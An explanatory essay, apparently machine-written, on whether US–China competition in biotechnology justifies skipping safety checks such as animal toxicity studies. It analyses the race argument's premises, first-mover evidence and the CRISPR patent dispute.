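# Race dynamics between states in emerging biotechnology: whether being first justifies ignoring risks

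## The argument and the terms it uses

Emerging biotechnology means newer techniques for reading, altering and building living things, of which genome editing is the best known. Governments compete in it for medicines, industry and military strength, and some officials, scientists and commentators describe this competition as a race, above all between the United States and China. Some of them conclude that a state should drop its usual safety checks, because if it keeps them it will lose to a state that doesn't.

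In a hypothetical case, a company asks the national drug regulator for permission to give a new gene therapy to a first group of patients. The regulator wants an animal toxicity study beforehand, which will take a year. A minister's adviser tells the regulator that a rival state requires no such study and will be treating patients a year sooner unless the regulator drops the requirement. Should the regulator give way?

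Real regulators hear a similar argument. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a roadmap for early clinical research from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes foreign competitors as "winning the race" for investment and intellectual capital. It lists toxicology work that companies misjudge and overdo among the causes of American delay. Karim Mikhail is acting director of the centre that reviews gene therapies at the US drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In *America Must Address Early Clinical Development*, he writes that phase 1 trials, the earliest tests in people, may take up to two years in the United States and take nine months in China. Unlike the adviser in the example, both HHS and Mikhail promise that patients' safety will not suffer.

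### What the technology covers

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created to advise it, defines biotechnology in *What Is Biotechnology, and How Will It Shape America's Future?* as the design and engineering of biological systems. The commission includes gene therapies and crops, as well as enzymes that pull rare earth elements out of mining waste, synthetic blood that needs no refrigeration, and DNA as a medium for storing data. Sequencing a human genome cost hundreds of millions of dollars in the early 2000s and now costs less than $1,000, and a machine that prints DNA to order costs tens of thousands. The breadth of the field matters for any argument about safety, because skipping a safety check could cause anything from a spoiled batch of enzyme to an epidemic.

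In genome editing, scientists insert, remove or rewrite DNA at chosen points in a single cell or a whole organism, as the World Health Organization (WHO) explains in *Human genome editing*. The most familiar tool, CRISPR-Cas9, pairs an enzyme that cuts DNA with a short guide molecule that matches the chosen stretch of the genome. The enzyme cuts there, and the cell makes the change as it repairs the cut. Risks include the enzyme cutting a similar stretch elsewhere and the patient's immune system attacking the editing components or the virus that carries them into the body.

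Somatic editing changes the DNA of a patient's body cells, and the patient's descendants do not inherit the change. Doctors have tried it against HIV and sickle-cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, and the FDA approved a CRISPR-based treatment for sickle-cell disease in 2023. Heritable editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so the change passes to descendants. A Chinese biophysicist produced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and in 2019 WHO's director-general called it irresponsible for anyone to proceed with such uses at that time. Smith and Hunt (2026), in *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, argue for waiting at least ten more years. They see little medical need and no proof of safety. One of their worries is mosaicism, in which only some of a child's cells carry the edit.

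Somatic and heritable editing can overlap. WHO's *Human genome editing* (2021), a framework for governing the technology, notes that editing components injected into the body might reach the testes or ovaries. Scientists could also edit ordinary body cells, turn them into stem cells and grow eggs or sperm from those. A regulator who approves a somatic treatment therefore has some reason to ask where in the body the editor ends up.

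Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. WHO's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) includes a narrower category, dual-use research of concern, which covers peaceful work that someone could easily use to cause harm with little or no modification. Two of WHO's case studies are the chemical synthesis of poliovirus and the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Rebuilding the 1918 virus let scientists study what made it so deadly, but anyone else with the method could, in principle, make it again.

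Biosafety is protection against accidents, through containment practices that keep people from exposing themselves to a pathogen, for example by pricking a finger on an infected needle, or releasing it by mistake. Biosecurity is protection against misuse, such as theft or deliberate release. The same measures usually help with both, but they can conflict. For example, a sign on a laboratory door naming the virus inside warns staff of the danger but also helps a thief find it. In its *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), WHO adds that the tools in its framework apply equally to biodefence laboratories, where scientists study dangerous agents to defend against them.

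### Safety steps and what each is for

A safety step is a test, review, containment measure or waiting period meant to find or limit harm. Other delays do not count as safety steps. For example, HHS lists budget and contract negotiations among the causes of delay in American trials, and a hospital that shortens those negotiations has not skipped a safety step.

Animal toxicology studies usually come before a human trial, and they guide its design as well as screening out poisons. Under US rules, a company must supply enough pharmacological and toxicological information to support its conclusion that the proposed trial is reasonably safe. FDA's *Preclinical Assessment of Investigational Cellular and Gene Therapy Products* (2013) says the animal and laboratory studies should provide a starting dose and a schedule for raising it, grounds for deciding which patients may enrol, a list of bodily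 signs for doctors to monitor, and a warning of any danger to family, carers or the general public. If the regulator in the example drops the study, doctors will know less about how much to give and what to watch for when the trial begins.

The FDA acknowledges that toxicity tests developed for ordinary drugs often do not suit gene therapies, and that no single animal model perfectly predicts what will happen in patients. Some products work only in human cells or on human genes. Testing those in animals may yield no information, so the company may do better to test an equivalent made for the animal.

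Trials in people then proceed in phases. Phase 1 gives the treatment to a small group, mainly to learn whether they tolerate it and at what dose. Phase 2 tests for signs that it works. Phase 3 compares it with existing care in many more patients, usually assigning them to one or the other at random. In announcing its roadmap, HHS (2026) called random assignment the gold standard for judging safety and effectiveness. The order of the phases limits how many people an unforeseen harm can affect. For the same reason, phase 1 investigators often wait between treating the first patient and the second, so that a delayed reaction appears while only one person has had the dose.

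Before any of this, an ethics committee independent of the researchers reviews the plan and judges whether the likely benefit warrants the risk. Informed consent is the patient's own check: the doctor explains the risks, and the patient, or a child's parents, may refuse. The committee is there partly to protect people who would agree to anything. Dawson and Ross (2026) write in *The Promise and Perils of Gene Editing* that a parent's desperation can make even extraordinary risks seem worth taking.

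Laboratory containment (sealed cabinets, filtered air, protective clothing) limits the harm from accidents with pathogens, which protects people who never agreed to take part. Disclosing deaths protects patients in the next trial, whose doctors may be about to use the same virus or dose. This is why it mattered that the published research from a Shanghai gene-editing trial left out the death of a six-year-old girl in 2025, as The Straits Times reported in *Chinese university investigating girl's death in gene-editing trial* (2026).

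### The race argument

A race is a contest in which at least two parties pursue the same prize, each responds to the other's progress, and the order of arrival matters. The race argument is the claim that being first in such a contest justifies skipping safety steps. Its premises, in the voice of the state that is making up its mind, are these:

1. We are in a race.
2. Coming first brings a large and lasting advantage.
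3. Safety steps cost time, and that time decides the outcome.
4. If we hold back, the rival will run the risk anyway.
5. Losing is worse than the added risk.

So we should skip the safety steps.

Any of the premises can be false even if the others are true. In the regulator's case, premise 1 is false if the rival is working on a different disease and pays no attention to what the company does. Premise 2 is about first-mover advantage, a gain for whoever arrives first that later arrivals cannot easily win back. A commanding patent might qualify, but a year of flattering headlines does not. Premise 3 is false if the company's factory needs fourteen months to make the therapy, because the twelve-month study can run during that time. Premise 4 is a prediction about how another government will act, and premise 5 is a comparison of two bad outcomes.

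Premise 5 also invites a slip. The adviser will probably set the whole loss from coming second against the added risk, yet skipping the study does not guarantee first place. It improves the odds. Let p be the chance of arriving first if the regulator keeps the study and q the chance without it. Let V be the difference in value between winning and losing, and R the expected harm that skipping adds. In terms of expected value, skipping is worth it only if

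(q − p) × V > R

If dropping the study raises the chance of arriving first from 50 to 60 per cent, the expected gain is only a tenth of V. Premises 1 and 2 concern the size of V, and premise 3 concerns the gap between q and p. Premise 4 concerns R, since the regulator does not add harm that would happen anyway. Even a favourable result settles the matter only for someone who thinks that only expected gains and losses count. Someone who believes patients have a right to a properly tested dose may refuse to do the calculation.

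People in public life seldom state all five premises together. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology firmly endorses the first two. "We are in a race to win the biotechnology future", it writes, and the countries that master the combination of biotechnology and artificial intelligence will shape how others use it for decades or longer. It warns that losing would weaken American economic and military leadership for generations. But the commission rejects the conclusion and wants the United States to prioritise safety, security and responsibility, because it believes that giving up American values for short-term gains would damage American leadership in the long run. That position is coherent only if safety steps would not make the United States lose the race, so the commission's main disagreement is with premise 3. *The AI Genetics Revolution Is Coming*, a commentary in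 The New Atlantis, describes a race for influence over ethics, in which the contest for dominance in artificial intelligence is ending the West's historic monopoly on shaping international bioethical norms.

### A weaker conclusion

A related but far more modest conclusion, which HHS argues for openly, is to drop only the steps that protect nobody. Its roadmap describes cases in which a further animal study delays a drug "without meaningfully protecting patients". This can happen when doctors already have enough human data, when animal studies are known to be useless for that class of product, or when toxicologists understand the class well enough to predict the result. The FDA has moved in the same direction with a September 2026 rule that replaces references to animal testing in its regulations with the broader term "nonclinical". The FDA says the rule does not change its standards of evidence.

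None of the five premises is necessary here. If a study protects no one, the patients who are waiting are reason enough to drop it, and would be even if no other country had a drug industry. *HHS, responding to China's rise, moves to fast-track early drug research* (Gardner, 2026) presents the plan as a reply to China, which is a fair account of the motive, but the justification is a separate matter.

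The weaker conclusion does require establishing whether this particular study protects anyone. The study in the gene therapy example may well do so. HHS proposes to weigh whether a drug's target and type are novel or familiar, and both are likely to be novel for a new gene therapy. Some of the work could still be dropped, since HHS also wants companies to reuse data from earlier products that share the same manufacturing and delivery methods. But a regulator who drops the whole study because a rival is a year ahead has not asked what the study protects against.

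### Two distinctions

The claim that races make states cut safety is descriptive, meaning it is about how states behave, while the claim that states are right to cut safety is normative, meaning it is about what they ought to do. History and experiments can support the descriptive claim without supporting the normative one, just as the fact that people drive faster when they are late for work doesn't prove that they should. But the descriptive claim also supports premise 4, because if races make states cut safety, a state's rival will probably cut it too. An official can therefore cite the same evidence as a warning about races and as a reason to join in.

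The other distinction is about who gets hurt. A private risk falls on the party that takes it, while a shared risk also falls on rivals and bystanders, as when a pathogen escapes. "Private" sounds slightly cold when the parties are states, because the official who drops the toxicity study and the patient who takes the untested dose belong to the same party, but only the patient is in danger. Somatic editing carries mostly private risk, although the FDA also asks companies to look for dangers to a patient's close contacts. Heritable editing is harder to classify, because the harm would begin with one country's children but would spread once their descendants moved and had children elsewhere.

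Premise 4 has different force in the two cases. A rival that skips its toxicity study endangers its own patients but not the regulator's, so "they will do it anyway" does not reduce the risk of skipping the study at home. A rival's careless pathogen laboratory endangers everyone, so an official can at least argue that much of the danger exists whatever the home state does. Still, a second careless laboratory increases the total chance of a leak, and part of the harm would fall on countries that are not in the race and have nothing to win from it.

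## When rivalry between states counts as a race

The race argument works only if states are actually racing, and states can compete for decades without doing so. Only in a race can a state lose its place by spending a year on a toxicity study. Premise 1 looks like the easiest to grant because the United States and China plainly compete in biotechnology, but that competition alone doesn't show that they are racing.

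### Four conditions

The definition of a race breaks down into four conditions, and an official can check each one:

1. There are rivals. At least two parties could each reach the prize without the other.
2. They want the same prize. Two companies seeking the patent on one molecule do, while two countries that merely work in the same field may not.
3. Each responds to the other. The test is whether a government would spend less or move more slowly if its rival stopped. If that is true of only one side, that side is chasing a state which has its own reasons for moving.
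4. The order of arrival matters. In the regulator's inequality, V must be above zero.

Premise 2 is stronger than the fourth condition because it requires V to be large and stay large. A contest can therefore be a race and still give a state little reason to hurry.

An arms race often fails the fourth condition. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist who modelled arms races in the first half of the twentieth century, wrote the change in one state's armaments as

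dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here x is the state's own stock of arms and y the rival's. The constant k measures how strongly the state reacts to the rival, a the burden of paying for what it already has, and g its standing grievances. The rival has an equation of the same form. The two stocks either settle at some level or keep climbing, and in neither case is there a point at which one state has won. A state that is behind this year can build more next year. If it skips testing its shells, it has a larger stock for a year but is left with the bad shells.

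In ordinary commercial competition, several sellers can share one market, and the third company to launch a type of drug may still earn well from it. A prestige contest does meet all four conditions, but the prize is being seen to finish first. When the Soviet Union lost the race to put people on the Moon, it lost little except prestige. Governments value prestige, but it is a weak reason to risk a patient's safety.

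Some races exist only in rhetoric. In the late 1950s, American politicians campaigned on a Soviet missile lead that did not exist. Belief in a race can still make officials hurry, so the descriptive claim that race talk leads states to cut back on safety can be true even when premise 1 is false.

### The security dilemma

A race that states only imagine can become real. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for situations in which one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Robert Jervis, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that the problem is worst when defence and offence look alike. They look very much alike in biodefence, because scientists need an engineered germ to test a vaccine against it.

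In September 2001 The New York Times reported on three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. The Pentagon had assembled a small germ plant from commercially available parts to learn whether terrorists could do the same. The Defense Intelligence Agency planned to make a strain of anthrax bacteria that Russian scientists had engineered, to find out whether the American vaccine still worked against it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans weapons but permits protective work, and American officials said all three projects were protective. An intelligence officer in Moscow or Beijing would have seen a bomblet, a hidden plant and a plan for a vaccine-resistant germ. The cautious response would have been to start similar defensive work in secret, which would then have alarmed Washington, even if neither government wanted a weapon.

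The same suspicion affects how each side interprets the other's laws and statements. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology argues that the United States must keep "superior and overwhelming capabilities" in biotechnology while maintaining its ban on biological weapons. Chinese planners have to decide whether to believe the commitment to the ban. China's biosecurity law of 2020 sorts biotechnology research by level of risk and controls the riskier work more tightly, which sounds like a safety measure. The commission describes the law as bringing the life sciences further under the control of the Communist Party and the army, and both descriptions may be accurate.

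### What the American commission claims

The fullest official case that a race exists is *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, which the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) sent to Congress in April 2025. The commissioners wrote that the United States had to act within three years or risk "a setback from which we may never recover". They predicted a "ChatGPT moment for biotechnology" and wrote that if China got there first, Americans would never catch up. They asked for at least $15 billion in federal money over five years and a two-track strategy to speed up American innovation and slow China down.

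The commissioners do not explain what that moment would be, and their own historical examples suggest there is no finish line. Americans flew first, fell behind in military aviation before the First World War, and had enormous advantages in the air in the Second. American companies invented the computer chip, then nearly lost the ability to make the most advanced ones, and the commission believes the country has since become a manufacturing hub again. The United States has led in biotechnology since the 1970s, but the commission says China has still overtaken it in key areas.

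NSCEB's *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (December 2025), a paper on drug development, warned that the three-year window was "closing far faster than anticipated" but gave no new date. The commission relied on counts of clinical trials and licensing deals, and on China's overhaul of its trial rules, which lets a trial begin if the drug regulator raises no objection within a set period. It credited the overhaul with improving quality as well as speed, but noted that investigator-initiated trials, which hospitals and researchers start themselves, are exempt from some of the rules. To the extent that China became faster by clearing a backlog, its speed gives other countries no reason to drop safety steps.

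The December paper also repeats one stakeholder's claim that every innovative American biotechnology firm has a "shadow" Chinese firm copying its work. If true, the claim would be good evidence of reaction, but the commission's staff could not verify it.

NSCEB's *U.S. vs. China* (June 2026) compares the two governments' records under the headings of national strategy, regulation, infrastructure, investment and data. It concludes that China "is actively running the NSCEB's playbook". This is doubtful, because the commission published its recommendations in April 2025, and by its own account China has treated biotechnology as a priority for 20 years and has been building up biological data for ten. Chinese officials probably did not need the recommendations to arrive at these policies. Safety has no separate heading and comes up under regulation, where the commission mentions a bill to improve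 risk assessments alongside complaints about bottlenecks.

The commission also has a stake in its conclusion. Congress created it to recommend ways "to preserve American dominance in this field", so it assumed from the start that there was a position to defend. Its vice chair, Michelle Rozo, is also a vice president of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor in national security technology, according to NSCEB's *Dr. Michelle Rozo*. Another commissioner, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, holds stakes in several biotechnology companies and did not have to sell them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Former Google CEO to serve on federal biotech commission*, published when he joined. The commission measures its success partly in legislation, and it counted 21 provisions reflecting its advice that had become law by January 2026.

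The trend the commission describes has outside support, but the claim that a lost lead can never be regained is the commission's own. Harvard's Belfer Center, which is independent of the commission, judged in June 2025 that the United States still led in biotechnology, but only narrowly. NBC DFW reported that the centre thought China had a more immediate chance of overtaking the United States in biotechnology than in artificial intelligence, semiconductors, space or quantum technology.

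### What Chinese officials write

China's legislature approved a new five-year plan on 12 March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the planners write that "major-country rivalry is growing more intricate and intense than ever" and that China must gain the initiative "in fierce international competition". They promise more research on gene editing, the precise delivery of molecules into the body and synthetic life, and faster development of cell and gene therapies. They name no rival state in the chapters on emerging industries and core technologies. The word "race-track" in those chapters refers to a way of choosing among Chinese research teams by having them compete.

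The plan calls for "unconventional measures" to achieve breakthroughs in biomanufacturing, computer chips and several other technologies. The measures it describes concern money and staffing: prizes, subsidies paid after results, and special arrangements for assigning talent. The phrase alone, though, could be read as permission to cut corners. The plan also makes balancing development and security a core principle, promises legislation on biopharmaceuticals and covers public safety in a separate chapter. Its biotechnology passages set research goals and contain no safety steps, so they neither support nor refute the idea that China means to win by skipping such steps.

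Accounts of Chinese biotechnology policy conflict. The Washington think tank FDD (2026) told the US International Trade Commission that Beijing describes biotechnology partly as an emerging area of military competition. *Washington's proposed new China curbs could deal costly blow for U.S. businesses* (2026), a commentary against American investment limits from China's state news agency, Xinhua, dismisses "so-called strategic competition" and calls biotechnology a field of "huge mutual benefits". That position is in tension with the plan's own references to fierce competition.

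| Text | Rival | Finish line | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSCEB, April 2025 | China | A "ChatGPT moment", undefined | Economic and military leadership |
| NSCEB, December 2025 | China | None | Leadership in new drugs, and the profits that pay for other research |
| NSCEB, June 2026 | China | None | "Global biotechnology leadership" |
| Five-year plan (EUCLERA), technology chapters | No state named | None; the plan runs to 2030 | Self-reliance and a dominant position in technology |
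| Xinhua, October 2026 | Denies the contest | None | Gains for both countries |

### Applying the conditions to the two countries

The United States and China are rivals in the required sense, since each can develop advanced therapies by itself. Some Americans want allies to join the US side. In *Allies in Innovation*, a report for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Rostoum (2026) urges the United States and Europe to pool talent, capital and research to prevent Chinese dominance.

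There is now strong evidence that the United States and China are reacting to each other. In October 2026, while Washington was preparing tighter rules on deals with Chinese companies, China's government drafted limits on exporting key biomedical technologies. These include cell and gene therapy platforms and "gain-of-function" platforms, which scientists use to give pathogens new abilities (Liu, 2026, *China looks to ban foreign acquisitions of critical biopharma platforms*). On 22 October the US Treasury proposed adding biotechnology to its screening of American investment in China (China Economic Review, 2026, *US Treasury considers investment controls on Chinese biotech*). Two days later China's commerce ministry reserved the right to respond (EconoTimes, 2026, *China Reserves Right to Respond to U.S. Biotech Investment Rules*).

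In that exchange both governments were competing to control money and know-how, and neither proposed to test less. The American plan to speed up early trials comes closer to a state changing its approach to safety in response to a rival, since HHS presented it partly as an answer to China. The Chinese trial reforms that began in 2015 responded to a domestic backlog that discouraged investment in new drugs.

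The assumption of a common prize is the weakest part of the argument. A state cannot come first in biotechnology as a whole, just as it cannot come first in chemistry. ChinaTalk's *A Biotech Strategy Toolkit*, a largely sympathetic reading of the April 2025 report, criticizes the commission for using "biotech" without separating research from regulation, or medicines from agriculture. Some narrower contests do have a prize for whoever finishes first, such as the patent on a particular therapy. Premise 1 can therefore be true of some projects but not others, and an official who relies on it ought to name the project.

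### The enhanced soldiers

Military enhancement is a hard case because, unlike the general contest, it seems to involve an enemy, a battlefield and an obvious disadvantage to being second. In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then US director of national intelligence, wrote in The Wall Street Journal that China had run tests on its own soldiers in the hope of giving them biologically enhanced capabilities. He published no evidence, and China's foreign ministry rejected the charge. A year later the US Commerce Department put China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes under export restrictions, citing work that included "purported brain-control weaponry". The department also did not publish the underlying evidence.

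Before Ratcliffe wrote, Elsa Kania and Wilson VornDick, outside analysts who study the Chinese military, had examined the open record. They reported in 2019 that Chinese military researchers were taking an interest in CRISPR, but called its use to enhance troops a hypothetical possibility. In 2023 the South China Morning Post described an experiment in which Chinese military scientists put a gene from the tardigrade, a tiny animal that tolerates radiation, into human embryonic stem cells. The cells survived X-rays better, but a result in cultured cells is very far from a radiation-resistant soldier.

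The NSCEB nevertheless warned in April 2025 of "genetically enhanced PLA super-soldiers" (the PLA is China's army). It based this warning on China's policy of merging civilian and military research, the Communist Party's past calls for "population improvement", Chinese studies of the genetics of intelligence, and the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. The scientist responsible for the babies was trying to make them resistant to infection, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. This is fair evidence of interest and justifies keeping watch, but it does not show a programme close enough to success for anyone to race against.

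Timing also weakens the case. A state that edited embryos today would have no adult recruits from them until the mid-2040s, so a rival would lose little by spending another year on safety tests. Somatic editing of serving soldiers could come sooner, but soldiers are under orders and cannot refuse as freely as patients can, which makes untested treatment harder to defend.

France's defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, addressed the problem in an opinion published days after Ratcliffe's article. The committee assumed that other armies might enhance their soldiers and wanted French research to continue so that France would not fall behind. But it ruled out any enhancement that would impair a soldier's free will, control over the use of force or return to civilian life. Florence Parly, the minister, said that not everyone shared France's scruples and that the country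 had to prepare for that. She added that invasive enhancements were not on the French forces' agenda.

The committee came close to accepting premise 4 but still rejected the conclusion. It reasoned that rivals' actions gave France a reason to study enhancement and to know what its troops might face, but no reason to give up limits meant to protect French soldiers from their own army. This reasoning has a weakness, because the committee expected to revisit its position as the technology develops, and research done to keep up with rivals can make the next step easier to take. Still, the French position is an example of a state taking a rival seriously without copying it.

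### Two industries that depend on each other

Critics of the race framing object that the United States and China share much of the work in biotechnology. *Closing the U.S. to Chinese Biotech Would Do Far More Harm* (ChinaFile, 2022) argues that biotechnology depends more than other high-tech industries on international collaboration, above all between these two countries. *At BIO, tension over China biotech deal regulation looms* (Wu, 2026) reports that American investors and executives fear blanket bans on Chinese deals would discourage entrepreneurs in the United States. It is hard to say which country came first if a drug begins in a Shanghai laboratory and reaches patients through an American company.

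But interdependence does not rule out a race. Britain and Germany traded heavily while they built battleships against each other before 1914. The NSCEB argues that dependence is itself the danger. In a 2024 survey that the commission cites, 79 per cent of American biopharmaceutical companies relied on Chinese contractors for at least some manufacturing. Later that year, China cut off American supplies of gallium and germanium, two metals used in semiconductors. The commission imagines Beijing withholding a cancer cure during a crisis over Taiwan. In its latest analysis, of 57 licensing deals, it warns that Western drug companies are handing over know-how as well as money, as Bettelheim (2026) reported in *New alarm over China controlling drug supply chains*. China's draft export limits make the fear more concrete.

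The House Select Committee on the CCP takes the same view, and several industry executives back it in *Endorsements Roll In for Select Committee's Biotech Policy Recommendations* (2026). Tom Eisiminger, who runs a medical company, compares reliance on China to an army's reliance on a supply line that someone else can cut. Some of these executives would gain from rules that hold back Chinese competitors, but the comparison is sound.

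But it supports a different policy from the race argument. A country that depends on a single foreign supplier needs stockpiles and a second source, and a second factory is useful even if it isn't the first to open. The factory also has to make medicines that doctors trust. David Bearss, a drug developer who endorsed the House committee's work, said that speed and cost matter, "but only if the data can be trusted".

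## What being first is worth

Premise 2 of the race argument is that coming first brings a large and lasting advantage. Business scholars have studied such advantages since the 1980s, mostly by comparing early and late entrants to new markets. Their findings apply only partly to states. A pioneering company that fails may disappear, but its country can still be home to the company that copied it. Even so, a lead benefits companies and states in much the same ways.

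### What the business research found

In the 1970s, business schools taught that the first company in a market could lock in customers and keep its rivals behind, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Lieberman and Montgomery (1988), in *First-Mover Advantages*, identified three plausible mechanisms for this. A pioneer can build a technological lead through experience or a patent, take scarce resources first, and win customers who would then find it costly to switch. Ten years later they added network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it.

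*First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a later survey by the same two scholars, defines first-mover advantage as the benefit a firm gets from entering a new market early. They advise suspicion of any appeal to this advantage that doesn't name a mechanism. The NSCEB's undefined "ChatGPT moment" invites that suspicion because the commission names nothing that would hold the losers back.

The evidence that pioneers do well is strongest for market share. Among American money market funds, first movers had an average share of 29 per cent, second movers 19 per cent and third movers 6 per cent. William Boulding and Markus Christen found that pioneers were more profitable than followers for about 12 to 14 years, but less profitable after that. A study of 46 major innovations found that the average time before a competitor entered fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched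 between 1967 and 1986.

Many early studies also overstated pioneers' success, because companies that went first and failed tended to drop out of the databases, and researchers then counted a follower as the pioneer. Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis studied the history of 36 product categories and found that 47 per cent of pioneers had failed. Lieberman and Montgomery dispute some of their classifications, such as treating Xerox as a latecomer to copying when it was first with plain-paper copiers. Even so, Lieberman now thinks that "on balance, first-movers don't do well", as he told UCLA Anderson Review. He still thinks being first is better in some circumstances, so the question is whether those circumstances hold in biotechnology.

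### Where a lead in biotechnology comes from

Patents are the clearest case of a large and lasting reward for being first. They last about 20 years from filing and protect medicines better than they protect most other products. A patent ends early if a court or patent office revokes it, and it loses much of its value if a rival finds another way to get the same result. Companies normally file before they test a product in people, so a regulator who waives a toxicity study does not help anyone get the patent. The study uses up some of the patent's life, although American law gives part of that time back.

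Some rewards depend on the order of approval. For seven years after the FDA approves a drug for a rare disease, it will not approve the same drug from another company for that disease. This matters for gene therapies because many treat rare diseases, but a rival can avoid the block by using a sufficiently different gene or delivery virus.

Being first with a gene therapy can be valuable when there are few patients. Most gene therapies that use a virus can be given only once, because the patient develops antibodies to the virus. If a few hundred people have a disease and the first company treats most of them, the second company has few patients left. This is probably the best commercial reason to hurry a gene therapy. The advantage lasts until enough new patients are born or diagnosed, and they can choose the better product. Scarcity of patients is a much weaker reason for a government to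 hurry, because its sick citizens get treated whichever company is first.

Accumulated data and skill are harder to copy than a finished product, but they also spread as staff change jobs and researchers publish. The economist Edwin Mansfield found that competitors generally had detailed knowledge of new products and processes within about a year of launch. Large collections of biological data give a longer-lasting advantage, but a latecomer can build its own. China launched its national biobank in 2016, and with 10 million samples it is already among the largest in the world. A toxicity study adds to a company's data, so a company that skips it reaches patients sooner but knows less about its own product.

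Capital and talent can keep a leader ahead for decades if early profits pay for the next advance. Samsung did this in memory chips by entering each new generation first, charging high prices while it had little competition, and spending the profits on the generation after. The NSCEB makes a similar argument about new drugs. The cycle breaks when a new technology makes the old skills less useful. European mobile phone operators, for example, pioneered second-generation networks but lost their advantage when the third generation arrived. Talented people can also leave. Many founders of leading Chinese drug companies trained or worked in the United States or Europe before going home.

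Control of supply often goes to a state that was not first. The United States gets 41 per cent of the starting materials for its drugs' active ingredients from China, which became a large, cheap supplier of materials for medicines invented mostly by companies elsewhere. Such control lasts until buyers pay for a second source, which can take years.

The advantage from military surprise tends to be brief. Germany surprised the Allies with chlorine gas at Ypres in April 1915, and by September the British were using gas too. Even the American atomic monopoly lasted only four years. A short advantage may be enough if it decides a war, but surprise depends on secrecy more than on speed. A rival that doesn't know about a project cannot race against it, so a secret project loses little by spending a year on testing unless someone discovers it.

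How long these advantages last depends on the pace of change. Fernando Suarez and Gianvito Lanzolla argue that pioneers do worst when technology moves quickly and the market grows slowly, because later entrants arrive with something better before the pioneer has sold much. Gene editing looks like that now. Scientists introduced base editing in 2016 and prime editing in 2019. Unlike Cas9, both change DNA without cutting through both strands. Meanwhile, few editing therapies have reached the market.

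### What the CRISPR patents secured

The contest over CRISPR-Cas9 is a good test of the patent mechanism because CRISPR-Cas9 is the field's basic tool and the dates decided who won. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier, who later shared a Nobel Prize for the work, filed their first American patent application in May 2012. Feng Zhang's team at the Broad Institute filed that December. The two groups have fought mainly over the tool's use in eukaryotic cells, the cells with a nucleus that make up plants and animals. Most of the money in medicine and farming depends on those cells.

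American law at the time favoured whoever invented first, even if someone else had filed earlier. In 2022 the US patent board found that the Broad had the tool working in eukaryotic cells by 5 October 2012 and that Doudna and Charpentier's side could not prove an earlier invention. An appeals court told the board to reconsider, and in March 2026 the board ruled for the Broad again. It concluded that Doudna and Charpentier's side was still working out important parts of the invention after the Broad had succeeded, according to IPWatchdog's *PTAB Upholds Priority Win for Broad Institute in CRISPR Patent Case* (2026). They appealed in May, as Tesfaye notes in *PTAB Reaffirms Broad's Priority in CRISPR-Cas9 Interference*. Two other claimants, ToolGen and Sigma-Aldrich, have cases on hold, and the law firm WSGR thinks it could take several more years to establish who owns the rights.

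European examiners came close to the opposite view in October 2025, when they revoked one of the Broad's patents. They judged that using the tool in eukaryotic cells was an obvious next step after Doudna and Charpentier's June 2012 paper, since several laboratories had managed it soon afterwards. The patent attorneys Mewburn Ellis reported in 2026 that none of the founding patents relevant to therapies had yet come through Europe's opposition and appeal process. China's patent office has upheld a patent belonging to Doudna and Charpentier's side, GEN reported, citing a company that licenses it. The law firm Gowling WLG points out that a company that wants to sell a therapy worldwide may therefore need licences from several owners.

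The winners of the US patent case earned licence fees, but a company on the losing side reached patients first. In December 2023, Vertex and CRISPR Therapeutics, which Charpentier co-founded, won approval for the first CRISPR medicine, the sickle-cell treatment Casgevy. Days later Vertex agreed to pay $50 million to Editas, which holds the Broad's licence, with possibly another $50 million and annual fees to follow. BioPharma Dive reported that Editas was far behind in bringing its own therapy to market and that the patent rights were helping to keep it in business. Editas then sold most of that future income for $57 million, according to Fierce Biotech's *Editas cashes in on portion of Vertex gene editing licensing agreement*.

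The patents also gave other companies a reason to look for different enzymes. The review *Emerging nucleases in crop genome editing* (2025) cites the cost of licensing Cas9 and its best-known alternative, Cas12a, as a reason to develop new ones. The Chinese farm technology company Wimi Biotechnology now edits maize with its own enzyme, CasY7, which it engineered partly to avoid the legal trouble around Cas9, according to Caixin's *China Races to Build Its Own Gene-Editing Toolkit* (2026).

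The date at issue in the American patent case over CRISPR was in 2012, more than a decade before a CRISPR medicine reached the market, so no regulator could have changed the result by waiving a study in patients or animals. The case was also hardly a contest between states, since American universities led both sides.

### What followers gain, and China as an example

A fast follower enters second and gains by copying the first mover's work, improving on it or avoiding its mistakes. Mansfield found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65 per cent of the pioneer's cost, and had duplicated 60 per cent of such innovations within four years. These figures are decades old and cover many industries, so they are only a rough guide to gene therapy, where manufacturing is difficult.

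Once one drug company has shown that acting on a certain protein treats a disease, another can design a different molecule that acts on the same protein. Lipitor was the fifth drug of its type on the American market and became the best-selling medicine in the world. The later company can also learn from the first drug's side effects before choosing its own dose, if the first company publishes them.

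Following a pioneer has limits. A company that waits too long finds the pioneer entrenched or the market crowded. It also needs capable scientists well before it enters, or it won't understand what it is trying to copy. The advantage of following ends when the company catches up, because it then has nobody ahead to learn from.

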